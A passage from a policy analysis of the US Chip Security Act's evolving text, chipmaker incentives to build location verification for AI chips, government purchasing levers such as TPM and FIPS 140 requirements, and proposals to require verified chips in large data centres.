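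The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, records 42 votes to 0. In either case, nobody seems to have opposed it. In June, Huizenga filed another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as a proposed addition to the House's NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

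In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to fold the Chip Security Act into the Senate's NDAA, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own NDAA that month, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

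Senator Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the bills needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Scott signalled his support shortly before a hearing at which senators questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

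Congressional leaders had not released the combined text of the NDAA by 4 December, though they expected to do so within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have no choice but to bargain. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so this bill is probably the Act's best chance of becoming law. If negotiators drop the Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

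### How the text changed

The June 2026 amendment is the best available guide to the final text, though negotiators may have changed the text since. The table compares the amendment with the earlier versions.

| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on the chip | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations |
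| Accepted mechanisms | No list | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days |
| Assessment of stronger features | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds a stronger feature appropriate | It "shall" require it | It "shall" require it | It "may" require it | It "may" require it |
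| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report | Licence holders must report | Commerce must make companies report failed checks | Commerce may make companies report failed checks |

The 2025 bills covered chips "outfitted with" location verification, which the chipmaker would have to build. The July rewrite, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed the wording to "secured by", so a guard or an inspector can secure a chip without the chipmaker building a location check.

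The same draft introduced the list of accepted mechanisms. In the June 2026 version they are:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements by a US company, or by another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a prohibited country.

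The amendment's "attestations" are statements by companies, not messages signed by chips. A company qualifies only if it keeps secure control over how the chips run, who repairs them and how it disposes of them. These conditions mostly suit large cloud companies.

The check's purpose also narrowed. The 2025 bills would have made licence holders report a chip that turned up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The June 2026 requirement covers only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. A ping-based check can detect this quite easily, because it doesn't have to tell neighbouring countries apart. But it would also pass a chip that an approved buyer had quietly resold to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

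The change from "shall" to "may" is smaller than it sounds. Under the 2025 wording, Commerce had to require a stronger feature only after deciding that it was appropriate, so a reluctant Secretary could have decided that none was. But if Commerce had decided that a feature was appropriate, "shall" would have obliged it to require that feature, and Congress or the courts could have held Commerce to it.

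The list of stronger features shrank as well. The 2025 bills directed Commerce to study tamper protection, workload verification and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June 2026 amendment names only tamper protection, although Commerce can add other methods.

If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible mechanisms by mid-July 2027, propose a rule by mid-September and finish it by late December. The assessment of stronger features would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have until the end of 2030 to require any of them. Several generations of chips could reach customers before a tamper-protection requirement applied.

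### Why a chipmaker might never build anything

CBO reads the committee version of the Act as requiring exporters to adopt mechanisms that could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Supporters often describe the Act less cautiously, as if it required changes to the chips. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal from an advocacy group, told members of Congress that the Act would make advanced chip manufacturers implement technical security measures. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

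Commerce would choose which of these a company had to use, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If Commerce accepted an audit for every sale, the chipmaker would not have to build anything. Faisal describes the December version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the choice probably remained after the negotiations.

Nvidia could also already have a way to monitor inventory. Faisal says Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits, so Commerce might accept its reports as an inventory, even though the operator controls the machines they come from.

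The example of a company exporting 1 million chips a year shows how much the list of mechanisms matters. The company earns $21,000 on each chip, spends $70 million on the feature, and loses another $210 million in sales because of distrust. Suppose also that the buyer pays for two on-site audits a year at $50,000 each. That comes to $10 a chip a year at a site with 10,000 chips and $200 at a site with 500.

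| Rule | Company doesn't build | Company builds | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every exported chip must have a location check | −$21bn | −$280m | +$20.7bn |
| Commerce accepts audits, and buyers don't mind paying for them | $0 | −$70m | −$70m |
| Commerce accepts audits, but buyers of half the chips would pay $200 a chip to avoid them | $0 | +$30m | +$30m |

The last two rows assume that the company loses no sales by building the feature, because a buyer who distrusts it can choose audits instead.

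Requiring the feature on every exported chip gives chipmakers an extremely strong incentive to build it. The company should build it even if it sees only a 2% chance that Commerce will enforce the rule, since 2% of $21 billion is $420 million. Waivers and late deadlines therefore weaken a real mandate less than they seem to. The one-year deadline, which Rehman objects to, does let more chips leave the country without a check. But a firmware update might take six months, so 180 days would have been very tight, and a year gives chipmakers no reason to skip the work.

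Accepting audits removes the $21 billion threat, so the remaining incentive depends on how burdensome buyers find the audits. In the last row, small sites with 500 chips each buy half the exports. Their owners would pay up to $200 a chip for a location check that let them avoid inspectors, which would bring in $100 million against a cost of $70 million. Break-even is at about 700 chips per site, where audits cost the buyer $140 a chip. At the higher published estimate for ping-based checks, $13.5 million in the first year, the break-even size rises to about 3,700 chips.

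This incentive is fragile because it depends on the chipmaker being able to charge for the feature and on Commerce making audits frequent and thorough enough to be a nuisance. Neither condition holds for the largest buyers, because a big American cloud company could certify its own chips using the inventory it already keeps. Chipmakers' most influential customers would therefore have the least reason to ask for a location check.

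Some chipmakers might start early because they don't know what Commerce will choose. If the firmware takes 180 days and a company waits for Commerce's report, 210 days after the Act becomes law, it would finish 25 days after the one-year deadline. If Commerce had chosen location checks and enforced the deadline strictly, the company would lose about $1.4 billion in profit on 25 days of exports. Starting early risks wasting only the $50 million engineering cost, so it pays if the company sees more than about a 3% chance of that loss. But chipmakers know that Commerce would probably grant extra time rather than halt billions of dollars of exports over a late firmware update.

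Another clause, however, gives chipmakers a reason to delay. Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A chipmaker that had finished a location check by then would make a strict rule easier to justify, while one that was still "evaluating options" could argue that the technique wasn't ready. The effect is probably small, since Nvidia has gone ahead with its own software anyway.

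### Industry objections and the answers to them

Many of the changes respond to industry complaints. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that when the committee approved the bill, Huizenga credited both the administration's technical help and industry feedback. Rehman suspects that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) led to the longer deadlines, which seems likely but is a guess.

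The SIA's objection that the requirement may not be feasible is hard to sustain for ping-based checks, given the working demonstration on the H100 and Nvidia's private assurance to Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, which Newsroom America reported. The objection is stronger for chips that can't answer a ping, such as those in storage or in data centres with no outside connection. The Act needs an alternative for these chips, and audits are the obvious one. But this justifies audits only for those exceptions, while the June text would let Commerce accept them for all chips.

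In a joint letter, trade associations have asked for NIST to evaluate the technology before any mandate. The June amendment would meet most of that request. Commerce, which includes NIST, would have to study the options, their costs and their feasibility, and consult companies, security experts and research centres before proposing a rule. However, the amendment doesn't name NIST, and it allows 210 days for the whole process.

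An evaluation is reasonable because a badly designed check could make smugglers look compliant, but an evaluation without a deadline could take too long. NIST took 14 years to update its standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, and a chipmaker could wait out a similar study without penalty. The June text sets a deadline, but Commerce must require a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its own report. If companies persuade officials to recommend audits in July 2027, the final rule can't easily go further.

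**"It will make the chips less secure."** Commerce would have to analyse this risk in its later assessments of stronger features. Nvidia has also raised the risk with investors. Under the amendment's rule of interpretation, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity. A similar clause first appeared in July 2025, without the word "meaningfully".

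This clause stops anyone reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but it doesn't ban BIS from requiring them. BIS might still be able to do so through a licence condition under its other powers, and a Gulf buyer's lawyer would notice that. Replacing the clause with "the Secretary may not require a kill switch" would be an easy way to reduce distrust. If it cut lost sales in the example from 1% to 0.5%, the company would save $105 million, more than the cost of the feature. But BIS would then need a new law if it ever wanted to disable smuggled chips remotely.

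The June amendment removes most of the risk that the Act will delay products, which is one of chipmakers' objections. It doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. It also exempts ordinary processors, network switches, anything not designed or marketed for data centres, and foundries that don't also design the chips. The RTX 4090 gaming card would apparently be outside the Act. However, a company could try to avoid the Act by selling a powerful chip under a different label. Commerce could also still require tamper-protection hardware later, because the limit on physical changes applies only to location verification.

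One objection to the requirement is that American chipmakers would lose sales to foreign rivals. The July 2025 draft responded by letting Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Such a rule could have imposed the same requirement on some foreign chips. The June 2026 version relies on a waiver instead. Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year and could suspend any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, if existing export powers had also failed to deal with the foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before the suspension.

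These conditions are demanding, so chipmakers shouldn't count on a waiver. But they would be judging the effect on sales mainly from their own figures, which would give them a reason to blame tracking for every customer they report losing. Commerce could ask for evidence that the buyer bought a foreign chip.

China's objection is broader. Chow quotes an embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, who responded to all three bills by condemning "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu doesn't mention tracking in the statement, so it provides little evidence of how Chinese buyers would treat a location check.

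### Wording that would get features built

The most useful change would be to separate what the chip can do from how each buyer proves where it is. A clause might read: "Every covered chip exported after 1 January 2028 must be able to answer a signed, timed location request." The chipmaker would have to build the feature to keep its exports, but buyers who objected to remote checks could choose audits instead if Commerce agreed. The company in the example would spend $70 million and perhaps lose a few wary customers, while refusing would cost it $21 billion.

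The duty should fall on the company that designs the chip. The June text applies to the exported product, and the exporter may be a server builder or distributor that can't write Nvidia's firmware. These exporters would press Nvidia for the feature, but only if they had no cheaper way to comply. The amendment already lets Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing a chip, so requiring designers to build the feature would not be a large extension.

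Audits need stricter terms too. The Act should call for random visits instead of "periodic" ones, and inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 100 chips are missing from a site that should have 10,000, inspectors who check 100 have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing, and those who check 300 have about a 95% chance. The chips should also sign a fresh random number during the inspection, which would expose dummy servers. Every audit would then depend on attestation, which would give chipmakers a reason to keep it working even for customers who refuse location checks.

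Reporting should be compulsory, as it was in the March version. If no one has to tell BIS when a chip fails its check, the check does little to deter smugglers or reward honest operators. The June text sensibly gives companies time to repair a faulty mechanism before they report, and a fixed period, say 14 days, would keep them from delaying the report further.

For tamper protection, a conditional mandate would work better than either version so far. Congress could set a test, such as independent laboratories failing to extract a chip's key within a set budget, and require Commerce to mandate tamper protection two years after a commercially available design passes. Chipmakers would know what would trigger the rule and roughly how long they would have to comply. But the industry could avoid the trigger by never submitting a design, so the government would have to be willing to test designs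 from outside companies and universities.

Congress could also make the reward more definite. The July 2025 draft mentioned faster licensing for chips with stronger features, but by June 2026 the text offered only unspecified "incentives" and a report that might recommend easier exports for chips with security mechanisms. In the example, a licence exception that raised exports by 5% would be worth $1.05 billion, but a recommendation in the report would be worth nothing until BIS acted on it.

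Some gaps would remain even with better wording. The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy servers there and export them illegally without a working check. Putting the check in the standard firmware would help, because chips would then carry it wherever they were sold, but the owner could leave it off.

Most of these changes don't need to be in the statute. Under the June text, Commerce would have to finish a rule within a year, and in that rule it could choose location checks, require random audits and make companies report failures. Its recommendations to Congress would come first and would limit the rule, so the seven months after the president signs the bill may matter more than anything negotiators change in December.

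## Using government purchasing

A government can also get governance features built by refusing to buy chips without them. This lever doesn't depend on where the chips go, so it could cover chips that stay in the United States, unlike export licences and the June text of the Chip Security Act.

### How a purchasing requirement works

An agency writes the feature into its purchase specifications. Suppliers certify in their bids that their product has it, sometimes with a laboratory certificate. The agency can reject a bid that doesn't meet the requirement, or sue if the certification turns out to be false. Agencies often buy through a server builder such as Dell or rent from a cloud company, so the chipmaker may hear about the requirement from its customers.

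An agency that requires a governance feature in the chips it buys hopes that the supplier will put the feature in everything it sells. Suppose a chipmaker sells 1 million chips a year, 20,000 of them to the government, and the feature needs a $20 component. Adding the component to the other 980,000 chips would cost $19.6 million a year. A second version of the silicon would cost far more, and even a second circuit board would need its own testing, stock and support, so the company would probably build one version for everyone.

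This reasoning fails if other customers dislike the feature. If 1% of them left, the company would lose $206 million in profit, and a separate government version would look cheap by comparison. It is also weaker for firmware features, because the company can turn them on for one customer at almost no cost.

### The Trusted Platform Module

In 2006 the US Army decided to require a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys, passwords and certificates, in its new computers, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). A year later, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) told buyers across the department to choose computers with a TPM "where such technology is available" and to justify any exception in writing.

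The TPM took up one paragraph of a memo mostly about encrypting laptops. In the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), officials said they wanted the chip in place for future security software. They didn't ask anyone to add it to old machines and noted that it was already standard on most new ones.

The Defense Department didn't create the market for PCs with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). In 2005 eWeek reported that Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Lenovo and others were already selling them. The market research firm IDC expected shipments to rise from about 20 million that year to over 250 million by 2010, far more than one department could buy. The department's TPM requirement probably helped a little. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* lists the department and some Fortune 1000 companies among the buyers that required a TPM in tenders, which gave PC makers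 a reason to keep including it.

Getting people to use the chip was much harder. By September 2011 more than 500 million PCs contained one, but Wilson (2011) reported that most companies hadn't switched it on. When a speaker at a conference sponsored by the National Security Agency (NSA) asked a room full of the technology's supporters to stand if they thought it was ready to deploy, nobody stood.

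Microsoft had more success. According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, manufacturers have had to include a newer version, TPM 2.0, in every new Windows PC model since July 2016 and switch it on by default. Windows 11, released in 2021, then required it to run. This mostly affected older and home-built PCs, because the 2016 rule applied only to manufacturers, as Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* explains. Hundreds of millions of PCs had a TPM before either requirement, so Microsoft's main contribution was getting it switched on.

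Microsoft could require TPMs in PCs because few PC makers can sell a computer that won't run Windows. Its leverage was closer to BIS's power to refuse a licence than to a customer's power to place an order. It also left the TPM optional on most servers, where AI chips go.

The Defense Department still requires TPMs, as NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) confirms. The NSA advises buyers to check each computer's TPM keys against the manufacturer's certificates on arrival, to make sure it is the machine they ordered. An export inspector could do much the same with a server in Malaysia.

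### FIPS 140

Agencies have less room for exceptions under FIPS 140, NIST's standard for cryptographic products. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an agency that needs cryptography must use a product that an independent laboratory has tested and NIST has validated. Agencies must treat data protected by anything else as unencrypted. Suppliers have put more than 5,000 products through the process.

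Even dominant suppliers had to get NIST validation. In 2008 the Defense Department told its staff not to use BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows Vista, because NIST hadn't validated it. In November 2026 NIST's *IUT List*, which covers products still in laboratory testing, had 13 entries from Microsoft, including a BitLocker component.

The rule already affects AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 2, which requires that tampering leave visible evidence. The source is *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a press release from Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia get the certificate. A security module for Nvidia's newer Vera platform has been in NIST's queue since August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

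Level 3, which generally adds key erasure, would be more useful against smugglers. NIST's list suggests that mass-market chips could reach it. Apple is seeking level 3 physical protection for the key store in its processors, and Marvell, which helps companies design custom AI chips, is seeking level 3 for security modules that go inside other chips. Level 3 certification still does not show that a chip could withstand attacks by a government laboratory.

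Two Beijing companies are also on the list, which suggests that Chinese firms will submit products to an American standard when the feature protects the product's owner.

The main problem is the queue for testing and review. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counted 285 products in review and 234 in laboratory testing. Two of Marvell's modules have been on the testing list since March 2024. Older FIPS 140-2 certificates stopped counting for new systems on 21 September 2026, and FedRAMP lets cloud companies waiting for a replacement keep the old product, or adopt the new one early, if they record this as a vulnerability. If AI chips faced a new requirement, laboratories would need more staff or agencies would have to grant similar exceptions.

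### How much the US government buys

The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the October 2026 quarter, or about 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share had hardly changed since the previous quarter, when they bought $48.7 billion out of $89 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

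Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for its sales to the US government, but the government's largest announced purchases allow a rough estimate. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two supercomputers for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice with 100,000 GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon and Nvidia plan federal "AI factories" with another 100,000.

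The Pentagon wants to buy far more, and has requested $29.5 billion for supercomputers and secure data centres in fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon calls this plan the AI Arsenal. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another request, which depends on a separate budget bill and may overlap with the first.

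The table assumes that each chip costs $30,000, that the announced systems are delivered over two years, and that half of each Pentagon request is spent on chips in one year.

| Buyer | Chip spending a year | Share of Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne supercomputers | $1.7bn | 0.4% |
| Amazon's federal AI factories | $1.5bn | 0.3% |
| AI Arsenal, if Congress funds it in full | $14.8bn | 3.4% |
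| Other Pentagon request, if funded in full | $2.1bn | 0.5% |
| Largest cloud companies | $240bn | 56% |

The government's share is under 1% without the Pentagon requests and nearly 5% with them. These figures leave out secret purchases and the ordinary cloud services that agencies rent, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Even with the Pentagon requests, the total is about a twelfth of what the largest cloud companies spend.

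A government can still give a chipmaker enough reason to add a governance feature even if it buys only a small share of the company's chips. In the worked example, a company that sells 1 million chips a year would spend $70 million on the feature. A buyer that takes 0.7% of the chips brings in $147 million in profit, so the company should add the feature to keep that buyer, as long as doing so doesn't drive away other customers. If the feature also loses the company 1% of its sales, the total cost rises to $280 million, and the government would need to buy more than 1.3% of the chips.

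### When every chip already has a buyer

These calculations assume that a lost order is a lost sale, which isn't true in a shortage. In November 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that cloud GPUs were sold out, and supply was still short the following summer. If a government order came with unwelcome conditions, Nvidia could sell the chips to Microsoft instead, and it might lose almost no sales even if the Pentagon stopped buying entirely.

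The government would then have to pay for the feature. On an order for 100,000 chips, it would add $520 a chip, or 1.7% of the price, which a buyer that needs the feature can afford. The 2007 encryption memo came with supplier discounts of up to 85%, but those were on software that cost almost nothing to copy. AI chips are scarce and expensive to make, so agencies can't expect suppliers to absorb the cost of the feature.

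The government could also reward chipmakers with long contracts. Nvidia's commitments to buy supply rose again in the October quarter, to $390 billion, so a fall in demand would be very costly. A promise to buy chips for five years would reduce that risk, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) praises the bill's support for multi-year purchases. But $20 billion a year is small compared with Nvidia's commitments. Such a promise would matter much more to a smaller chipmaker, whose biggest customer could be a single national laboratory.

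The government could have more influence by working through the cloud companies. FedRAMP could require attestation for any chip that processes federal data, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google might then find it simpler to ask for the feature in all their chips. But if the feature was unpopular or expensive, they would probably confine it to the separate regions they already run for government customers.

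### Features that protect the buyer and features that report on the buyer

TPMs and FIPS 140 both help the organisation that buys the product, while a location check for export control mainly helps someone else. The underlying technology can be identical, since both kinds of feature may use the same secret key to sign the same kind of message. They differ in who sends the request and who sees the answer.

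| Feature | What the buyer gets | What an outsider learns | Would a federal agency want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation checked by the buyer | Proof that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Nothing | Yes |
| Tamper protection | Keys that are hard to steal | Nothing | Yes, especially where an enemy might reach the chip |
| Location check run by the buyer | An inventory of its own chips | Nothing | Perhaps |
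| Location check run by BIS | Very little | Where the buyer's chips are | Probably not |
| Workload verification | A way to prove claims to others | Facts about what the chip computed | Rarely |

Government purchasing suits features that protect the buyer, because the buyer has reasons to pay for them, test them and keep them switched on. It suits BIS location checks less well, because an agency that required one would be paying to monitor itself, and a classified data centre wouldn't let its chips respond to an outside server. Congress has told the Pentagon to hide or reduce the persistent identifiers on some devices used in sensitive national security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

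Purchasing could still do a lot indirectly for location checks, which depend on a key that is hard to extract and firmware that can sign with it. Defence agencies want both for their own security. If federal orders paid for a level 3 key store in the standard chip, BIS could later require a location check that uses it, and the chipmaker would only have to write firmware. This is the best use of government purchasing, because licence conditions are less effective at getting tamper protection built than any other hardware. The Energy Department could, for example, announce now that supercomputers delivered from 2030 must have such a key store.

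### Openings in the defence bills

Congress has told the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI purchases. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the provision, which covers counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The resulting framework will go into defence contract rules and the certification scheme for contractors, as Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains. Attestation and tamper protection are obvious ways to address counterfeiting and tampering.

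However, the provision binds companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A chipmaker that only sells hardware isn't clearly among them, so the pressure would again have to come from its customers. The definition of covered technology includes "all associated components", which could mean chips, but its examples are all software and data. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives companies an argument against anything that would delay a new chip.

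The 2027 bill may make new requirements harder to impose. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House version would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products. Nvidia GPUs are commercial products. An agency could probably still describe the chip it wants in the specifications for a particular supercomputer, and the Pentagon may prefer to do this on a large scale anyway. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the AI Arsenal was meant to "maximize federal buying power", according to FedScoop.

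### European public buyers

The European Union plans to help pay for several AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would each have about 100,000 advanced chips under its original plan. At $30,000 a chip, the chips for each centre would cost about $3 billion, close to the cost of the chips in both Argonne machines. If the public funders agreed on one specification, they could have as much influence over chip design as American agencies do.

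They would probably welcome attestation that their own engineers could check. Governments outside the United States have joined this kind of arrangement before. Canada runs the FIPS 140 validation programme with NIST, and NATO took part in the 2007 encryption purchase. They would probably be less receptive to a feature that reports to Washington, because Europe is paying for the gigafactories partly to depend less on foreign technology companies. A buyer with that aim could write a specification that forbids the chip from answering any server outside the EU.

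A chipmaker's European customer would then prohibit the feature, while American law would require it if the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses location checks. Most of Europe can currently buy these chips without a licence, so BIS has no simple way to insist on the feature there. The compromise that might suit host governments in Asia, in which they run their own landmarks and report only failures to BIS, could also work in Europe. The chipmaker could then meet both specifications with one product, and the European buyer would get an inventory it might want anyway.

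## Requiring verified chips in large data centres

Public agencies buy only a small share of AI chips, but a government can also regulate private buyers. It could require data centre operators above a certain size to install only verified chips, meaning chips with the governance features the rule specifies. Chipmakers would have to supply those features or lose their largest customers.

The largest cloud companies account for about 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If the chipmaker in the worked example sold the same share of its 1 million chips to operators covered by the rule, refusing to build the feature would cost it about $11.8 billion a year in profit, while building it would cost $70 million. A chip shortage would do little to reduce that loss. Nvidia could find other buyers for chips the Pentagon turned down, but its remaining customers would have to more than double their orders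 to replace the cloud companies.

The threat is weaker if chipmakers doubt that the government would carry it out. If no chipmaker had the feature ready by the deadline, the rule would stop the construction of large data centres, and few governments would let that go on for long. The government therefore has to set a deadline that chipmakers can clearly meet.

### Chips that export rules miss

A rule on data centre operators would cover sites that export licences and the Chip Security Act don't, such as an American company's data centre in Virginia. It would also cover chips that companies design for their own use, such as Google's TPUs, and chips from foreign suppliers. If Malaysia adopted such a rule, Huawei couldn't win orders from large Malaysian sites by advertising its chips as tracking-free.

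However, large cloud companies are the operators least likely to sell their chips to smugglers, so BIS would learn very little from checking the location of chips in a Virginia data centre. The rule would reduce smuggling mainly by getting the feature into standard chips, including those sold to resellers who supply smugglers. It would be more directly useful for checking how large sites use their chips, for example whether they are keeping to an agreed limit on training. That requires workload verification and tamper protection, the features that changeable licence conditions give chipmakers the least incentive to build. Operators also have their own reason to want tamper protection, because their data centres hold valuable AI models.

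### Proposals and the nearest existing rules

Most of the detailed proposals come from people designing international agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a register of where chips are, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip.

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It would give countries 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that other countries can monitor. Inspectors and cameras would do most of the checking at first, because the team considers today's on-chip security too weak. On-chip mechanisms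 could take over as they improved. The team accepts that governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement.

Other designs put the requirement on the chips from the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments require new AI chips to work only if they securely confirm their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would first apply the requirement to foreign data centres that hold special US export approval. If countries later agreed to limit AI training, the requirement would spread to the leading AI companies' own sites, and soon to others, because a company could otherwise run a secret project elsewhere.

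Recent American bills would regulate data centres but not the features of their chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* covers electricity, water and tax. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarised by Sanders and Casar, relies on a new federal agency, prison terms and export controls.

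No jurisdiction seems to have adopted a rule requiring verified chips in data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions for approved foreign sites came close, but BIS never enforced them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governance features in hardware is adoption, not technical feasibility.

The closest existing rule on which chips a site may install is a Chinese one about the chips' origin. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story citing two unnamed sources, reports that new data centres with any state funding must use Chinese AI chips. The guidance could affect many sites, since TechInformed cites a Reuters finding that more than $100 billion of state money had gone into AI data-centre projects since 2021. The Chinese case suggests that a government can dictate chip purchases on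 a large scale when it helps fund the data centres. However, China had domestic suppliers ready to fill the orders, whereas nobody yet sells a chip with reliable workload verification.

### Megawatts or chips

A rule needs a threshold, and existing laws and proposals set it at very different levels. Texas's S.B. 6, a law on large electricity users, applies to loads of 75 MW or more, according to Utility Dive. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would make sites above 50 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to PYMNTS. The table converts each threshold into a number of chips at about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use.

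| Law or proposal | Threshold | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 6 | 75 MW | 75,000 | In force |
| Schiff's grid-cost bill | 50 MW | 50,000 | Proposed |
| Warner's disclosure rules | 25 MW | 25,000 | Proposed |
| Sanders' moratorium | 20 MW, plus high-power racks or liquid cooling | 20,000 | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Draft |

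Power is the easier measure to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount but still few enough to regulate. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

But a site's power doesn't show what the site is used for. The same paper cites 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. Sanders' bill addresses this with a further test of whether the site can deliver 20 kW to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid. A megawatt threshold also lets sites below it do more computing over time, because each new generation of chips does more per watt.

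Counting chips in H100-equivalents avoids that problem but makes the regulator depend on the operator's records. Using both measures seems best. Regulators could require every site above 10 MW to declare its AI chips, and every operator with more than, say, 20,000 H100-equivalents to install verified ones.

If the aim is to limit AI training, even a threshold set as a fixed number of chips would become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a threshold of 100,000 chips would have to drop to about 11,000 after two years to cover the same capabilities.

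An operator might also split a large site into small ones. Sanders' bill counts connected sites with the same owner together, but five 19 MW sites in different towns would each stay under its 20 MW limit. Counting all of a company's chips would close this gap. Few companies would split a site just to avoid paying for a cheap feature, since extra buildings and slower connections would cost far more. The operators who would split their sites are mainly those trying to hide what they do, and they may also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres.

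*The Closing Window* proposes dealing with small sites by restricting small buyers' direct chip purchases and having them rent from large data centres instead. That would bring more chips under the rule but give the biggest cloud companies even more power over their customers.

### The cost for a 100-megawatt site

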